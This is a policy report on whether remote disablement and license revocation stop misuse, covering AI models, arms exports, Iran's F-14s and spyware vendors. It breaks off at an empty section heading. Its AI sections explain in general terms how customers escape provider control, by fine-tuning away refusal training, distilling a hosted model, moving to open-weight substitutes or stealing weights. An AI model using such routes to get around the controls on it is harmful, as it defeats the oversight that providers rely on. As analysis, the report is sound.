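# How Well Remote Disablement and License Revocation Stop AI Misuse

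## What remote disablement and license revocation are, and how to tell whether they work

Remote disablement means making a product stop working from a distance after someone has bought or received it. License revocation means withdrawing the legal right to use a product, with or without a technical means of enforcing the withdrawal. The two often go together, but either can happen alone. A lender can remotely stop a borrower's car from starting while the borrower still has the legal right to drive it, and a software company can terminate a customer's license while the program keeps running.

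Sellers remotely disable products and revoke licenses over unpaid bills, expired subscriptions and government sanctions. They also do so to stop downstream misuse, meaning harmful or forbidden use by a customer or by someone who got the product from a customer. Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) close the accounts of people who use it for fraud or hacking, and some policy proposals would extend the same idea to the chips that AI runs on. How much misuse this prevents depends first on what connection, if any, the seller keeps to the product after the sale.

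### Four kinds of hold

*The Tethered Economy* (Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski) calls a product "tethered" when it stays persistently linked to its seller, and counts consumer goods with embedded software as tethered already. Tethers vary considerably in strength, and some sellers have no tether and rely on a promise instead.

A contract alone is the weakest form of control. Apple's *Software License Agreement for iTunes* limits what users may copy with its music program, but the contract itself does not stop someone from breaking those terms. Apple would have to learn of the breach and then persuade the user to stop or a court to act. Governments that export weapons obtain similar promises about who will keep the weapons and for what purpose.

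A seller can withhold parts or updates that a product depends on. HP builds many of its printers to block ink cartridges with non-HP chips, and its online updates can block cartridges that previously worked. A refilled cartridge still prints if it keeps its original HP chip, and owners of most models can decline updates. Withholding support works more slowly. According to Microsoft's *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025*, Windows 10 computers still function but no longer get free security fixes, so their risk from viruses grows. Owners could also enroll in a program that extends the fixes to October 2027. A buyer who needs a product for only a month therefore loses almost nothing when support ends.

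A device that responds to a remote command can stop at once. For example, lenders fit cars with starter interrupters so that they can prevent the engine from starting when a borrower falls behind on payments. In *The Internet of Torts* (2019), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls the general practice "remote interference" and defines it as using an over-the-air update to alter or deactivate a physical device. This control lasts as long as the device can receive the signal and the buyer leaves the mechanism in place.

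When a service runs on the seller's own computers, the buyer never has the product. Music streaming is a familiar example, and Apple's terms for its online services, including Apple Music, have a section on termination and suspension. A customer whose account Apple closes can't restore access by repairing or reprogramming a machine, and needs a new account or a different service.

One product can have several of these controls. For example, an HP update that blocks a printer cartridge is both a remote command and a way to keep the owner dependent on HP's chips.

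### Which hold an AI company keeps

An AI model is a computer program that learns from data how to produce text, images or predictions. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so how much control an AI company keeps over it depends mainly on where the weights are.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers and customers use the model over the internet. They can use a website or phone app, or connect their own software through an API (application programming interface), which carries requests to the model and answers back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) arranges these options on a scale from models no outsider can use, through apps and APIs,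 to full release. It gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of API access, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of open weights.

A hosted model runs on the provider's own computers, so the provider can monitor the users of its API, limit how fast they send requests, and block them at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*). The developer of an open-weight model has only a contract to rely on. Under the license for its Llama models, Meta may end the agreement if the user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. But the copy on the user's machine keeps working, and Meta cannot recall it. Some developers require a signed agreement before the download. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, write that such agreements let a developer vet each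 user once, but judge them of limited practical use against unauthorized use or redistribution.

The largest open-weight models need several expensive processors, which many users rent from a cloud company. That company can cut off a user by closing the account, even though the model's developer has no way to stop the user.

Two further techniques let a customer change a model or copy part of it. Fine-tuning is further training of a model, usually on a small set of examples. Businesses use it to fit a model to their own work, but it can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Some providers sell fine-tuning of hosted models through an API. The altered model stays on the provider's computers, so closing the account still cuts off the customer's access, whereas a person who fine-tunes downloaded weights keeps the altered model.

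Distillation is training one model, the "student", to imitate the outputs of another, the "teacher". A customer who collects enough answers from a hosted model can train a student on them, and the student will still work if the provider later bans the customer. Distillation can also produce a smaller model, and Solaiman and colleagues point to a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 small enough for a personal computer. Stealing a hosted model's weights would free the thief from the provider's control more completely than distillation does, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

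### The steps that must all succeed

A strong hold stops misuse only if the seller uses it on the right customer and the customer then gives up. Several things have to go right in order. Someone must notice the misuse and trace it to a particular customer. The seller must decide to act. The cutoff must take effect, so that the product really stops. After that, the buyer must neither get the product working again (restoration) nor carry on with a different product or supplier (substitution). Since a failure at any step lets the misuse continue, the shares multiply:

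share of misuse stopped = share detected × share acted on × share of cutoffs that take effect × (1 − share restored or replaced)

"Detected" here means both noticed and traced. Each share is calculated only from the cases that passed the previous step, so the share acted on is a share of detected misuse, and the share restored or replaced is a share of the cutoffs that took effect.

Suppose a seller detects 50% of misuse and acts on 50% of what it detects. Suppose also that 90% of its cutoffs work, and that 60% of the customers it cuts off restore or replace the product, leaving 40% who don't. The seller then stops 9% of misuse (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.09). Making every cutoff work would raise this only to 10%, while acting on every detected case would raise it to 18%. The product of the four terms can't exceed the smallest of them, so a seller that detects 5% of misuse can't stop more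 than 5% by cutting customers off, however well its cutoffs work.

Detection depends on the kind of misuse as much as on the product. A car lender knows about nearly every late payment because it keeps the accounts, but its starter interrupter would do little against a borrower who used the car for burglaries, because the lender would not know about them. The provider of a hosted model receives every request and can at least look for abuse. The developer of an open-weight model receives nothing from a copy on someone's own machine, so it detects almost no misuse there unless the harm comes to light in some other way.

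Whether sellers act depends partly on cost. Crootof describes how lenders usually waited for two or more missed payments before repossessing a car, because repossession was expensive and awkward. With starter interrupters, some lenders now disable the car within days of a single missed payment. Commercial interest can also discourage sellers from acting. Solaiman and colleagues list competitive pressure to widen access and reduce friction for users among the factors that affect how well a company manages misuse.

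Sellers have little control over substitution. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that if one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can switch to it. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. So for any misuse that last year's best hosted model could support, a substitute that nobody can switch off probably already exists.

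The formula treats a cutoff as instant, but in practice some of the harm comes first. If a fraud would have run for 30 days and the seller ends it on day 20, only a third of it was left to prevent, and the invented 9% shrinks to 3%. The shares also depend on what is counted. If 100 customers misuse a product and one of them does half the damage, catching that customer means detecting 1% of the misusers but 50% of the misuse, measured by damage. Combining shares from different groups of customers can also give a wrong result. The people a seller catches are probably the more careless ones, who may also be worse at getting back in, so a seller that improves its detection could see its restoration rate rise.

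### What to measure

Few sellers publish all four shares, but investigators can often observe what happened after a particular cutoff. Five measures cover most of it.

Time to cutoff is the time from the start of the misuse until the product stops working. Sellers tend to count from the day they noticed the misuse, which leaves out the time before that and can make a slow response look quick. Time to restoration is the time from the cutoff until the buyer gets the disabled product working again. If the buyer has not restored it by the end of a study, the accurate entry is "not restored so far", because any later restoration would go unrecorded.

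Measuring substitution requires knowing how many of the buyers who lost the product carried on with another one, and how much worse or more expensive the replacement was. If the replacement does only half the job, the seller has still partly succeeded.

Cost to the buyer is the money, time and lost function that a cutoff imposes, whether or not the buyer recovers. For AI, this cost varies widely. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that in early 2025 a customer could send text to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, through a hosting company for about $5 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Running the same model on one's own hardware took at least eight specialized processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. A banned customer with no other host would face that higher cost to keep using the model, while one who could open a second account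 would lose very little.

The last measure is harm to innocent users, including customers the seller cuts off by mistake and other people who relied on the product. Crootof cites reports of parents who could not take a child to the emergency room and of lenders disabling cars that were idling in an intersection. According to the *USASF Servicing, LLC* case page of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, an auto-loan servicer in Georgia wrongly activated starter interrupters nearly 80,000 times. The CFPB's 2023 lawsuit alleged at least 7,500 wrongful disablings and more than 71,000 wrongful warning tones, so roughly one wrongful activation in ten disabled a car. At least 1,500 disablings came after the company explicitly promised not to disable the vehicle. The company went bankrupt and never answered the complaint. In 2024 the court found it liable by default and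 ordered a $10 million penalty and about $32.6 million in relief to consumers, for these and other practices. Nobody contested the figures in court, and calculating an error rate would also require a count of rightful activations.

### Deterrence and the cases nobody publishes

A seller's power to cut customers off may also deter people from attempting misuse. The formula leaves out this effect, which could matter more than everything in it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fear of a cutoff keeps 20 of every 100 would-be misusers from trying. If the seller then stops 9% of the misuse by the other 80, about 27 of the original 100 do no harm, 20 of them because of fear.

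The number of people a switch deters is very hard to measure, because a person who gives up the idea leaves no record, and neither does one who goes straight to a different supplier. The seller sees fewer cases either way, but total misuse falls only when people give up. Comparing products that have a switch with products that lack one is also difficult, because their users may differ in other ways. Crootof notes, for example, that starter interrupters let riskier borrowers qualify for cars. If borrowers with the device missed more payments than borrowers without it, the device might have failed to deter them, or lenders might just have fitted it to the people most likely to miss payments.

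Published cases are a biased sample. Companies choose which enforcement actions to announce, and they have little reason to describe a ban that a customer quickly got around. Journalists and courts focus on failures and abuses; the starter-interrupter figures, for example, became public because a regulator sued. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks, so we rarely know what share of all AI cases the published ones represent.

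Published cases include only misuse that somebody detected. They can show how often cutoffs took effect and how often buyers came back, but not what share of abusive customers was detected. Estimating that share requires a second, independent search. If outside investigators find 30 abusive customers and the seller had already caught 10 of them, the seller's estimated detection rate is about a third. This estimate is probably too high, because both searches will tend to find the same careless people.

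## Exported weapons: audits and the withdrawal of support

Arms exports are one of the few kinds of sale in which outside auditors have examined how a seller detects misuse and how it responds. The United States is the world's largest supplier of weapons and military services to other countries. It transferred $117.9 billion worth in fiscal 2024, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

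Governments that receive these weapons promise to keep them secure, to use them only for authorized purposes such as self-defense, and not to pass them on without US approval. Federal law also requires end-use monitoring, in which the US government checks that exported weapons stay with the agreed user and are used for the agreed purpose.

### What the inspectors look at

In commercial sales, a foreign buyer deals directly with an American manufacturer, which needs an export license. The State Department monitors these sales through a program called Blue Lantern, which resembles the identity checks that other sellers run on their customers. Officials may check a deal before they grant the license, before the goods ship, or after delivery. They confirm that the buyer and any intermediaries exist and that the order is genuine. After delivery, they check that the goods arrived and that the recipient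 is following the terms. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, which summarizes the program's annual results, reports that the department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications for possible checks.

The Pentagon monitors weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. Under its Golden Sentry program, military staff at US embassies must make at least one routine check every quarter, which they do during other duties. On one visit to a foreign base, according to GAO, staff saw US helicopters undergoing maintenance and later filled in a monitoring report. Elsewhere, an official noticed markings on US vehicles that suggested the host government had moved them to an unauthorized unit.

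Sensitive items, such as night-vision devices and some missiles, get enhanced checks. Once a year, embassy staff assess the security of the storage site and count the items by serial number. One count showed that night-vision devices were missing. An inspector in another country told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if one was broken, examined the missile for tampering.

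All of these checks cover where a weapon is, who has it and whether anyone has tampered with it, but they show very little about how it is used. A helicopter that fired on a village last week may be back in its hangar when the inspector visits, and the inspector will record no violation. GAO concluded in 2022 that end-use monitoring was not designed to detect the use of weapons for unauthorized purposes, and asked the Pentagon to evaluate whether its Golden Sentry program gives reasonable assurance against such use. Two years later, Pentagon officials were still working with the State Department on a study. Since 2023, the State Department has had a separate process for reports that US weapons harmed civilians.

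### Incidents without findings

GAO's 2025 audit covered January 2019 to February 2025. State is responsible for investigating possible violations but kept no systematic list of them, so the best available record was a Pentagon agency's list. In February 2025 that list contained 158 incidents, of which 105 were closed and 53 open. GAO found no information on the status or result of any investigation for 76 of them. The other 82 include 20 that were still open, 30 that were closed without a clear finding, and 32, a fifth of the full list, that had a clear finding on file.

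Some of the unresolved cases were serious. In April 2022 State learned that an adversary had obtained US equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The list gave the missile's serial number and marked the case closed in 2024, but the responsible official told GAO he had never investigated it. Another official could not remember a 2020 report that a US military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organization. Of the 53 open cases, 23 had been with State for more than three years.

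The list also omitted three incidents that GAO found other sources had reported directly to State. Embassy staff were unsure what they had to report because State had never defined it. Staff in four countries told GAO that they might first work with the host government to fix a problem such as the wrong kind of lock on a storeroom. A Pentagon official said that staff might not report poorly secured night-vision devices because they feared damaging relations with the host country. Outside the inspections, State or the Pentagon learned of 12 incidents from the news or social media and 15 from the foreign governments.

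State told Congress about three violations in those six years. In one, the recipient had not properly secured US equipment. The other two happened in the same country, where a hostile non-state group was operating US vehicles. State took 30 weeks to decide on one of these two and report it. The law requires State to report promptly when a substantial violation "may have occurred", but officials told GAO that they usually wait until they have confirmed one. State could not show that it had considered whether to report most of the other incidents.

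GAO made six recommendations. State agreed with all of them, and in June 2026 GAO still listed all six as open:

- Tell Pentagon and embassy staff which incidents to report, and how soon. State was working on this.
- Set required steps and deadlines for investigations. State said that guidance was forthcoming.
- Name the office responsible for investigations in the department's manual, which assigned the job to nobody. State planned to update the manual.
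- Record the status and findings of each investigation. State planned to issue guidance once it had procedures for tracking them.
- Share the findings with the Pentagon and embassy staff. State planned to work out procedures with the Pentagon.
- Set procedures for deciding whether to report an incident to Congress, and for recording the decision. State planned guidance here too.

### Overdue checks in wartime

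Enhanced checks depend on inspectors being able to reach the weapons. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) examined these checks during a war. The United States sent Israel $13.4 billion in military aid after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Before the war, only 69% of the sensitive items available for inspection had up-to-date checks, according to the Dayton Daily News. By November 2024 the share was 44%, and checks on the other 56% were more than 30 days overdue.

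Noury (2025) in Defense News describes the same percentages as the share of items for which the Pentagon kept records. The Dayton account fits the figures better, since an item can be overdue for a check only if it is recorded. That account implies that the 44% excludes weapons Israeli forces had already deployed or fired, which the embassy office had not tracked accurately either. Overall knowledge of the sensitive items was therefore probably worse than 44% suggests.

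The office blamed the fighting and a staff shortage, and The Jerusalem Post adds that State Department travel restrictions kept inspectors away. The inspector general made four recommendations, one of them fully redacted in the public version. Officials completed one by updating the records of deployed items. The US military command for the region agreed to inspect the embassy office in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon agency that runs arms sales agreed to an in-person or virtual compliance visit. The Post also notes the inspector general's warning that gaps in monitoring do not imply that Israel misused the weapons, but the gaps do not rule out misuse either.

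Ukraine had a similar problem. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) found that in June 2023 serial-number counts were overdue for $1.005 billion of $1.699 billion in sensitive items, or 59% by value. The Intercept (2025) reported that later reviews found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks. Since 2022 the Pentagon has also let governments in hostile environments count their own weapons and report the results. These counts are better than none, but they rely on the governments being checked.

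Monitoring rules may soon change. A February 2026 executive order called for a review of the enhanced checks as part of a drive to promote arms sales, according to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*.

### Unfavorable results in Blue Lantern

According to the firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the State Department closed more than 350 Blue Lantern cases in fiscal 2025 and judged 27% of them unfavorable. The firm had put the share at more than a third the year before. The most common reason in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 29 cases officials had damaging information about a foreign party or thought it unreliable, and in 20 they could not confirm that anyone had ordered or received the goods. They could not confirm that the foreign party existed in 9 cases and found insecure storage in 5. These counts total 118, but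 27% of 350 is only about 95, so some cases apparently had more than one reason.

The 27% figure doesn't measure misuse, because a buyer who refuses to answer questions may be hiding a diversion or may just resent the questions. It also doesn't describe arms exports in general, because State uses its watch list to select suspicious applications. The figure may have fallen from the previous year because buyers behaved better or because officials chose different cases. Results for single regions change even more from year to year. Half of the cases in South and Central Asia were unfavorable, up from about a sixth, but the region accounted for only 4% of the checks that State began that year, or roughly 16.

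### What followed detection

Under US law, a government that substantially violates its promises becomes ineligible for further sales and deliveries. It stays ineligible until the President determines that the violation has stopped and receives assurances that it won't recur. The President can allow some sales to continue by certifying that ending them would significantly harm US security. The penalty affects future shipments, and the recipient keeps the weapons it already has.

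Suspensions were rare. GAO documents one, in which State confirmed a transfer violation, paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars planned for it. State kept few records, so there may have been others. Many incidents on the list, such as a storeroom with the wrong lock, would not justify a suspension.

Sales mostly continued during investigations. GAO chose 12 incidents for close study, each involving a different government, and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those governments while the incidents were under investigation. Suspicion alone is a weak reason to stop selling, and State decided that at least one of the 12, suspected of misusing an aircraft, had broken no rule because the agreement had not clearly limited how it could use the aircraft. But for 10 of the 12, State could produce no documents showing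 any finding or action, so officials who approve a sale may not know that the buyer has been suspected of violations. In one case, more than a year into the investigation, the United States was considering selling the buyer more weapons similar to one it had possibly tampered with.

State responded to unfavorable Blue Lantern results with similar measures. It denied or returned license applications, removed parties from licenses, added names to its watch list and referred cases to its compliance office. A denied license can prevent misuse completely if the check comes before the shipment and the buyer has no other supplier.

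GAO describes no case in which the United States disabled a weapon after delivery. Its examples are mostly trucks, missiles and night-vision devices, which the seller normally has no way to send a command to. For weapons like these, the seller's strongest control after delivery is to withhold parts, repairs and new versions.

### Iran's F-14s after 1979

Iran's F-14 fighters are an unusually long-running example of what happens when a supplier cuts off support for a weapon it has already delivered. The United States imposed an embargo on Iran over a political rupture rather than misuse of the jets, but a cutoff for misuse would work the same way. The F-14 was a US Navy interceptor with a powerful radar and a long-range missile, the Phoenix. Iran, then an American ally, ordered 80 and received 79, starting in January 1976, according to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*.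 The sale included ten years of spare parts.

The Islamic Revolution of 1979 made Iran and the United States enemies. Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026) recounts that the new government at first discussed selling the jets back. That November, students seized the US embassy in Tehran, and President Carter imposed sanctions that were partly meant to keep F-14 parts out of Iran. In 1981 an Iranian agent asked the London office of Grumman, the manufacturer, for parts, and the US government refused to license the sale. The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* quotes the Navy's explanation.

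In Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats*, an Iranian officer said that American technicians from Hughes, which made the Phoenix missile, also sabotaged 16 of the missiles by hand before leaving Iran. That was about 6% of the 284 that Iran had received by late 1978. The officer said that Iran later repaired all 16 with parts stolen from the US Navy.

When Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iran needed the jets. Most were not operational or had radars that did not work, but within days of the first clashes about a dozen were flying patrols. Estimates of how many flew after that vary widely. The most detailed come from two US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reports, *Iran's Air Force* (1984) and *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984), a study of airfield images. For later years, The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019) cites an industry survey, and Michigan Public quotes the aviation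 analyst Tom Cooper.

| Date | F-14s in working order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 30 of 76 | CIA |
| December 1983 | 14 to 20 | CIA, from images |
| July 1984 | 10 to 15 of 70 | CIA |
| 1984 | 40 | Smithsonian magazine |
| 1986 | 25 | Smithsonian magazine |
| 2019 | about 24 | The National Interest |
| Early 2026 | about 10 | Michigan Public |

The CIA's and Smithsonian's counts of the F-14s Iran had in use in 1984 differ by a factor of nearly three. The CIA's image analysts assumed that jets in shelters were out of use if they saw no activity nearby, which could make their count too low. Smithsonian relied heavily on Iranian pilots, who had reason to be proud of the fleet and may have overstated its condition. It also reports that about 40% of the F-14s were combat-ready at any one time, which would be around 30 jets, fewer than its own figure of 40. Farzin Nadimi of the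 Washington Institute, a think tank, gave Michigan Public a range of 20 to 30 for the war as a whole, which is between the two counts.

Causes other than the embargo probably explain most of the early decline in Iran's F-14 fleet. The CIA estimated that 46 of the 76 jets were already out of action in September 1980, less than a year after the sanctions began, even though Iran supposedly had years of spare parts in stock. Many American-trained pilots and technicians had fled, been imprisoned or lost their jobs after the revolution, and the foreign technicians had gone home. Later, ground crews feuding with the pilots sabotaged aircraft and forced several F-14s into emergency landings.

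The embargo's effect is easier to see between 1980 and 1984. The number of working F-14s fell by at least 15, but the CIA counted only six wartime losses. It concluded that restrictions on American parts had "played a key role" in grounding aircraft across Iran's air fleet. F-14 parts were almost impossible to find because only the United States had them, while tires, seats and some electronics for other jets were available on the gray market, often at inflated prices. The CIA's figures for July 1984 only partly fit this explanation. About 21% of Iran's remaining F-14s worked, compared with 44% of its F-4s, an older American fighter, but only 25% of its F-5s worked, even though the F-5 was a simpler jet. Smithsonian rejects the explanation and blames heavy flying and a lack of qualified mechanics.

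The jets that did fly also lost some of their capability. By 1984 few of the Phoenix missiles worked, because of poor storage, missing parts and a coolant shortage, and a lack of batteries ended their use in 1986. The CIA suspected that some of Iran's aircraft were flying with broken subsystems. Even so, Iran claims that its F-14s shot down at least 160 Iraqi aircraft, of which The Space Review counts 55 as confirmed. Iran mostly used them to guard oil facilities and other important sites. The cutoff, which began before the war, did not keep the F-14 out of it, but it probably reduced how many flew and what they could do.

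Iran stripped some jets for parts to keep others in the air. The CIA saw the number of working aircraft in Iran's air force rise slightly in late 1983 and suspected that Iran had become better at stripping jets for parts. Iran also hired foreign technicians, about 120 of whom were doing or supervising the most difficult maintenance in 1984. It tried to make parts itself, but decades later a US customs official estimated that it could produce only about 15% of F-14 parts, Ynetnews reported. The rest had to come from the original stock, stripped aircraft or smugglers.

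Smuggling was risky for the people involved, but it went on for decades. In 1985 US authorities arrested eight people in an investigation of F-14 parts allegedly stolen from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk and sent to Iran. In 1998 an Iranian-born American pleaded guilty to attempted smuggling of F-14 parts and received five years in prison and a $125,000 fine. The US military's surplus sales were another possible source of parts for Iran. Undercover investigators for GAO (2006) bought 12 microcircuits used in the F-14 at liquidation sales. When the Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them torn apart by machine rather than store them in the desert, to keep any parts from reaching Iran.

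About 10 Iranian F-14s still worked when war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, 47 years after the revolution. Satellite images from March show at least eight wrecked at Isfahan after Israeli airstrikes. According to The Space Review, the fleet is gone, but Cooper thinks some of the wrecks were wooden decoys.

### Whether the F-35 has a kill switch

In early 2025 a rumor spread on social media that the United States could remotely disable the F-35, the stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for it and its allies. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two allies were publicly reconsidering their future fighter purchases amid tensions with Washington. On March 18 the Pentagon office that runs the program responded that "there is no kill switch", in a statement that Lockheed Martin also posted on its website. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported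 F-35s* reports that Belgium's chief of defense, General Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that a remote shutdown was possible, and that the Swiss defense department said Switzerland could use its weapons for its own defense without anyone's consent.

These denials come from interested parties. The Pentagon and Lockheed Martin want to keep selling the jet, and Belgium and Switzerland have to defend their choice of it. But their statements agree, and nobody has produced evidence of a hidden switch.

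The critics' stronger argument is that the United States could ground foreign F-35s without a kill switch. Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the German arms company Hensoldt, told local media that it could do so by blocking important software updates, The Defense Post reported. Gizmodo argued that the dependence on American software amounts to a kill switch in practice. Vansina defended the jet, but he described a program that relies on worldwide logistics, with spare parts moving between the countries that fly it, which supports part of the critics' argument. A country excluded from that pool could fly only until its parts ran out, and the United States would not have to send any signal to the jets.

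It is hard to say how long that would take. Iran had a large stock when its embargo began and could strip jets for parts, and it was still flying F-14s decades later. An F-35 owner that draws on a shared pool may hold fewer parts of its own. F-35 readiness is also already low. US auditors found that only 25% of the fleet could perform all of its missions in fiscal 2025, even with the normal supply of parts and updates (Scanlon, 2026, *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*). An embargo on the F-35 would therefore probably take effect faster than the one on the F-14, but a government that misused its jets in a war lasting a few weeks could still finish before running short of parts.

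Some buyers have reacted to their dependence on American support before any cutoff. Business AM's *F-35* (2026) reports that concern about sovereignty has led some countries to choose alternatives such as Sweden's Saab Gripen, and that others are developing next-generation fighters without the United States. The leverage itself therefore drives some buyers away, and the United States has no parts or updates to withhold from a country that buys its jets elsewhere.

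## Vendors that revoked spyware, business software and cloud services

Customer secrecy is a problem for companies that sell surveillance tools to governments, as it is for arms exporters. But surveillance vendors often have more control after the sale than arms exporters do, because software may need the vendor's servers, updates or license to keep running. Several vendors have used that control against customers accused of abuse. Most of these cases became public because a journalist, researcher or victim exposed the abuse.

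### NSO Group's own figures

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that lets a government agency extract data from a target's smartphone. The company's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* listed 60 customers in 40 countries, about half of them intelligence agencies.

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) describes a "kill switch" that shuts down a customer's whole system and disconnects it from the phones it has infected. NSO says the customer cannot reverse this. Its lawyers also told the reporting network behind OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds* that the company had shut down customers' systems "multiple times".

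NSO is much weaker at detecting abuse because it does not operate Pegasus and cannot see in real time whom its customers are spying on. Pegasus keeps a log of each operator's activity that the customer can't alter, but NSO audits it only during an investigation and with the customer's permission. In 2021 NSO wrote that refusing to cooperate "shall lead to immediate suspension", but by 2023 it wrote only that refusal "can result in" suspension.

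NSO's published figures cover overlapping periods. The first row comes from the TechCrunch article *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, and the others come from NSO's two reports.

| Period | Reports of misuse | Investigations | Customers cut off | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2021 | not given | not given | 5 | over $100 million |
| 2020 | 12 | 5 | 1 | not given |
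| 2021 to 2023 | 39 | 19 | 6 | $57 million |

Outsiders raised 11 of the 12 cases in 2020, and NSO attributed the "vast majority" of recent allegations to outside sources such as the media and human rights groups. In seven of the 2020 cases, NSO either lacked the information to investigate or concluded that the allegation did not involve its system. Of the five it investigated, one ended in termination, two led to extra safeguards, and two were still under review when NSO published these figures.

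The six customers that NSO cut off in three years would be a tenth of the 60 it had in 2021. That is a fairly high rate for a company that sells to governments, and the lost revenue, about $9.5 million per customer, suggests that the cutoffs were a substantial sacrifice. But the figures come from NSO, which doesn't name the six customers and counts suspensions together with terminations, so some of the six may have regained access.

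Two of NSO's other claims are weaker. In 2021 it wrote that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus over three years. People who never learn their phone was hacked can't allege misuse, so this figure is weak evidence of how common abuse is. In 2023 NSO credited its compliance program with a significant fall in reports of misuse. But it received 39 reports in three years, an average of 13 a year, compared with 12 in 2020. Reports may have fallen within the three years, but NSO gave no annual figures.

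NSO also turns away some buyers before a sale, much as AI companies do with identity checks on accounts. Human rights concerns led it to reject about 15% of potential new Pegasus deals between May 2020 and April 2021, and about 10% of new opportunities from 2021 to 2023.

Almost nothing is known about what customers did after losing Pegasus. NSO does not publish their names or how long the abuse had lasted. After someone used Pegasus against Lama Fakih, a Human Rights Watch employee, NSO said it had seen no evidence that an existing customer had targeted her number. Human Rights Watch (2022) pointed out that a former customer could have done it, or that NSO could have relied on incomplete information from its customers. An agency that loses Pegasus may also keep the data it has already collected. NSO's contracts mention deletion only as one remedy that the customer itself may take.

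A customer cut off by one vendor can buy from another. The Atlantic Council mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors regularly set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid export controls (*Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, 2026). The Israeli vendor QuaDream, for example, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers. When a company attracts scrutiny, its founders and staff also tend to move to new ones.

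### Hacking Team, Cellebrite and Paragon

In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of files stolen from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to police and intelligence agencies. The files included internal emails that show how the company discussed abusive customers in private.

Hacking Team's public policy was to suspend support for customers who abused its software, which would soon become useless without updates. After the leak, the news site Motherboard reported that the company could also suspend or shut down each client's system remotely, and had not told them.

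Hacking Team was slower to use this power. In February 2014 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked the company's software to attacks on journalists at ESAT, an Ethiopian broadcaster with staff in the United States. Human Rights Watch studied the company's leaked emails in 2015 and found that it had asked its Ethiopian client for an explanation and accepted the reply that the target belonged to a banned opposition group. Hacking Team suspended the client about 15 months after the first known attack, and only after Citizen Lab reported further attacks on ESAT in March 2015. Within a few months the company was discussing a new contract with Ethiopia, under closer supervision.

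Hacking Team sold its software to Sudan's intelligence service in 2012 for €960,000. United Nations investigators monitoring the arms embargo on Darfur began asking about the sale in 2014, and the company suspended the customer that November.

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, makes tools that unlock and copy phones in police possession. In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and the domestic intelligence agency had used them on the phones of journalists and activists, including a journalist whose phone police took in February 2024. The authorities then installed NoviSpy, a Serbian spyware program, on some of the phones. Ten weeks after the report, in 2025, Cellebrite announced that it had stopped the "relevant customers" in Serbia from using its products.

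Exposure alone had not stopped the abuse. Amnesty later showed that Serbian police had used Cellebrite's tools to break into a student protester's phone on December 25, nine days after its first report. Cellebrite's decision could make it harder for the authorities to unlock phones, but it did not affect NoviSpy, which Cellebrite did not make. In February 2025, someone tried to infect the phones of two Serbian investigative journalists with Pegasus. If a Serbian agency was responsible, as Amnesty suspected, it already had a substitute that worked without physical access to the phone.

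Paragon, also Israeli, sells spyware called Graphite. WhatsApp announced on January 31, 2025 that someone had used Graphite to target about 90 of its users. The targets included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and two founders of an Italian group that rescues migrants at sea. Paragon ended its Italian contracts within about a week.

Paragon later said it had offered Italy a way to check whether anyone had used Graphite on Cancellato, and that it ended the contracts because the government refused. Italian officials said the decision was mutual. In June 2025 a parliamentary committee concluded that the intelligence services had lawfully monitored the rescue group's founders, and found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. Citizen Lab soon confirmed a Graphite infection on the phone of another Fanpage journalist. Paragon had therefore cut off a customer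 whose worst alleged abuse was still unproven, and no one had identified who hacked the journalists.

In all of these cases, outsiders such as forensic researchers, UN investigators or the maker of a messaging app brought the abuse to light. Vendors may also find abuse themselves and deal with it quietly, so the share that outsiders find is probably lower than these cases suggest. NSO's 2020 figures are a better guide because they include cases that never became news, and outsiders still accounted for 11 of 12.

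### Business software in Russia after 2022

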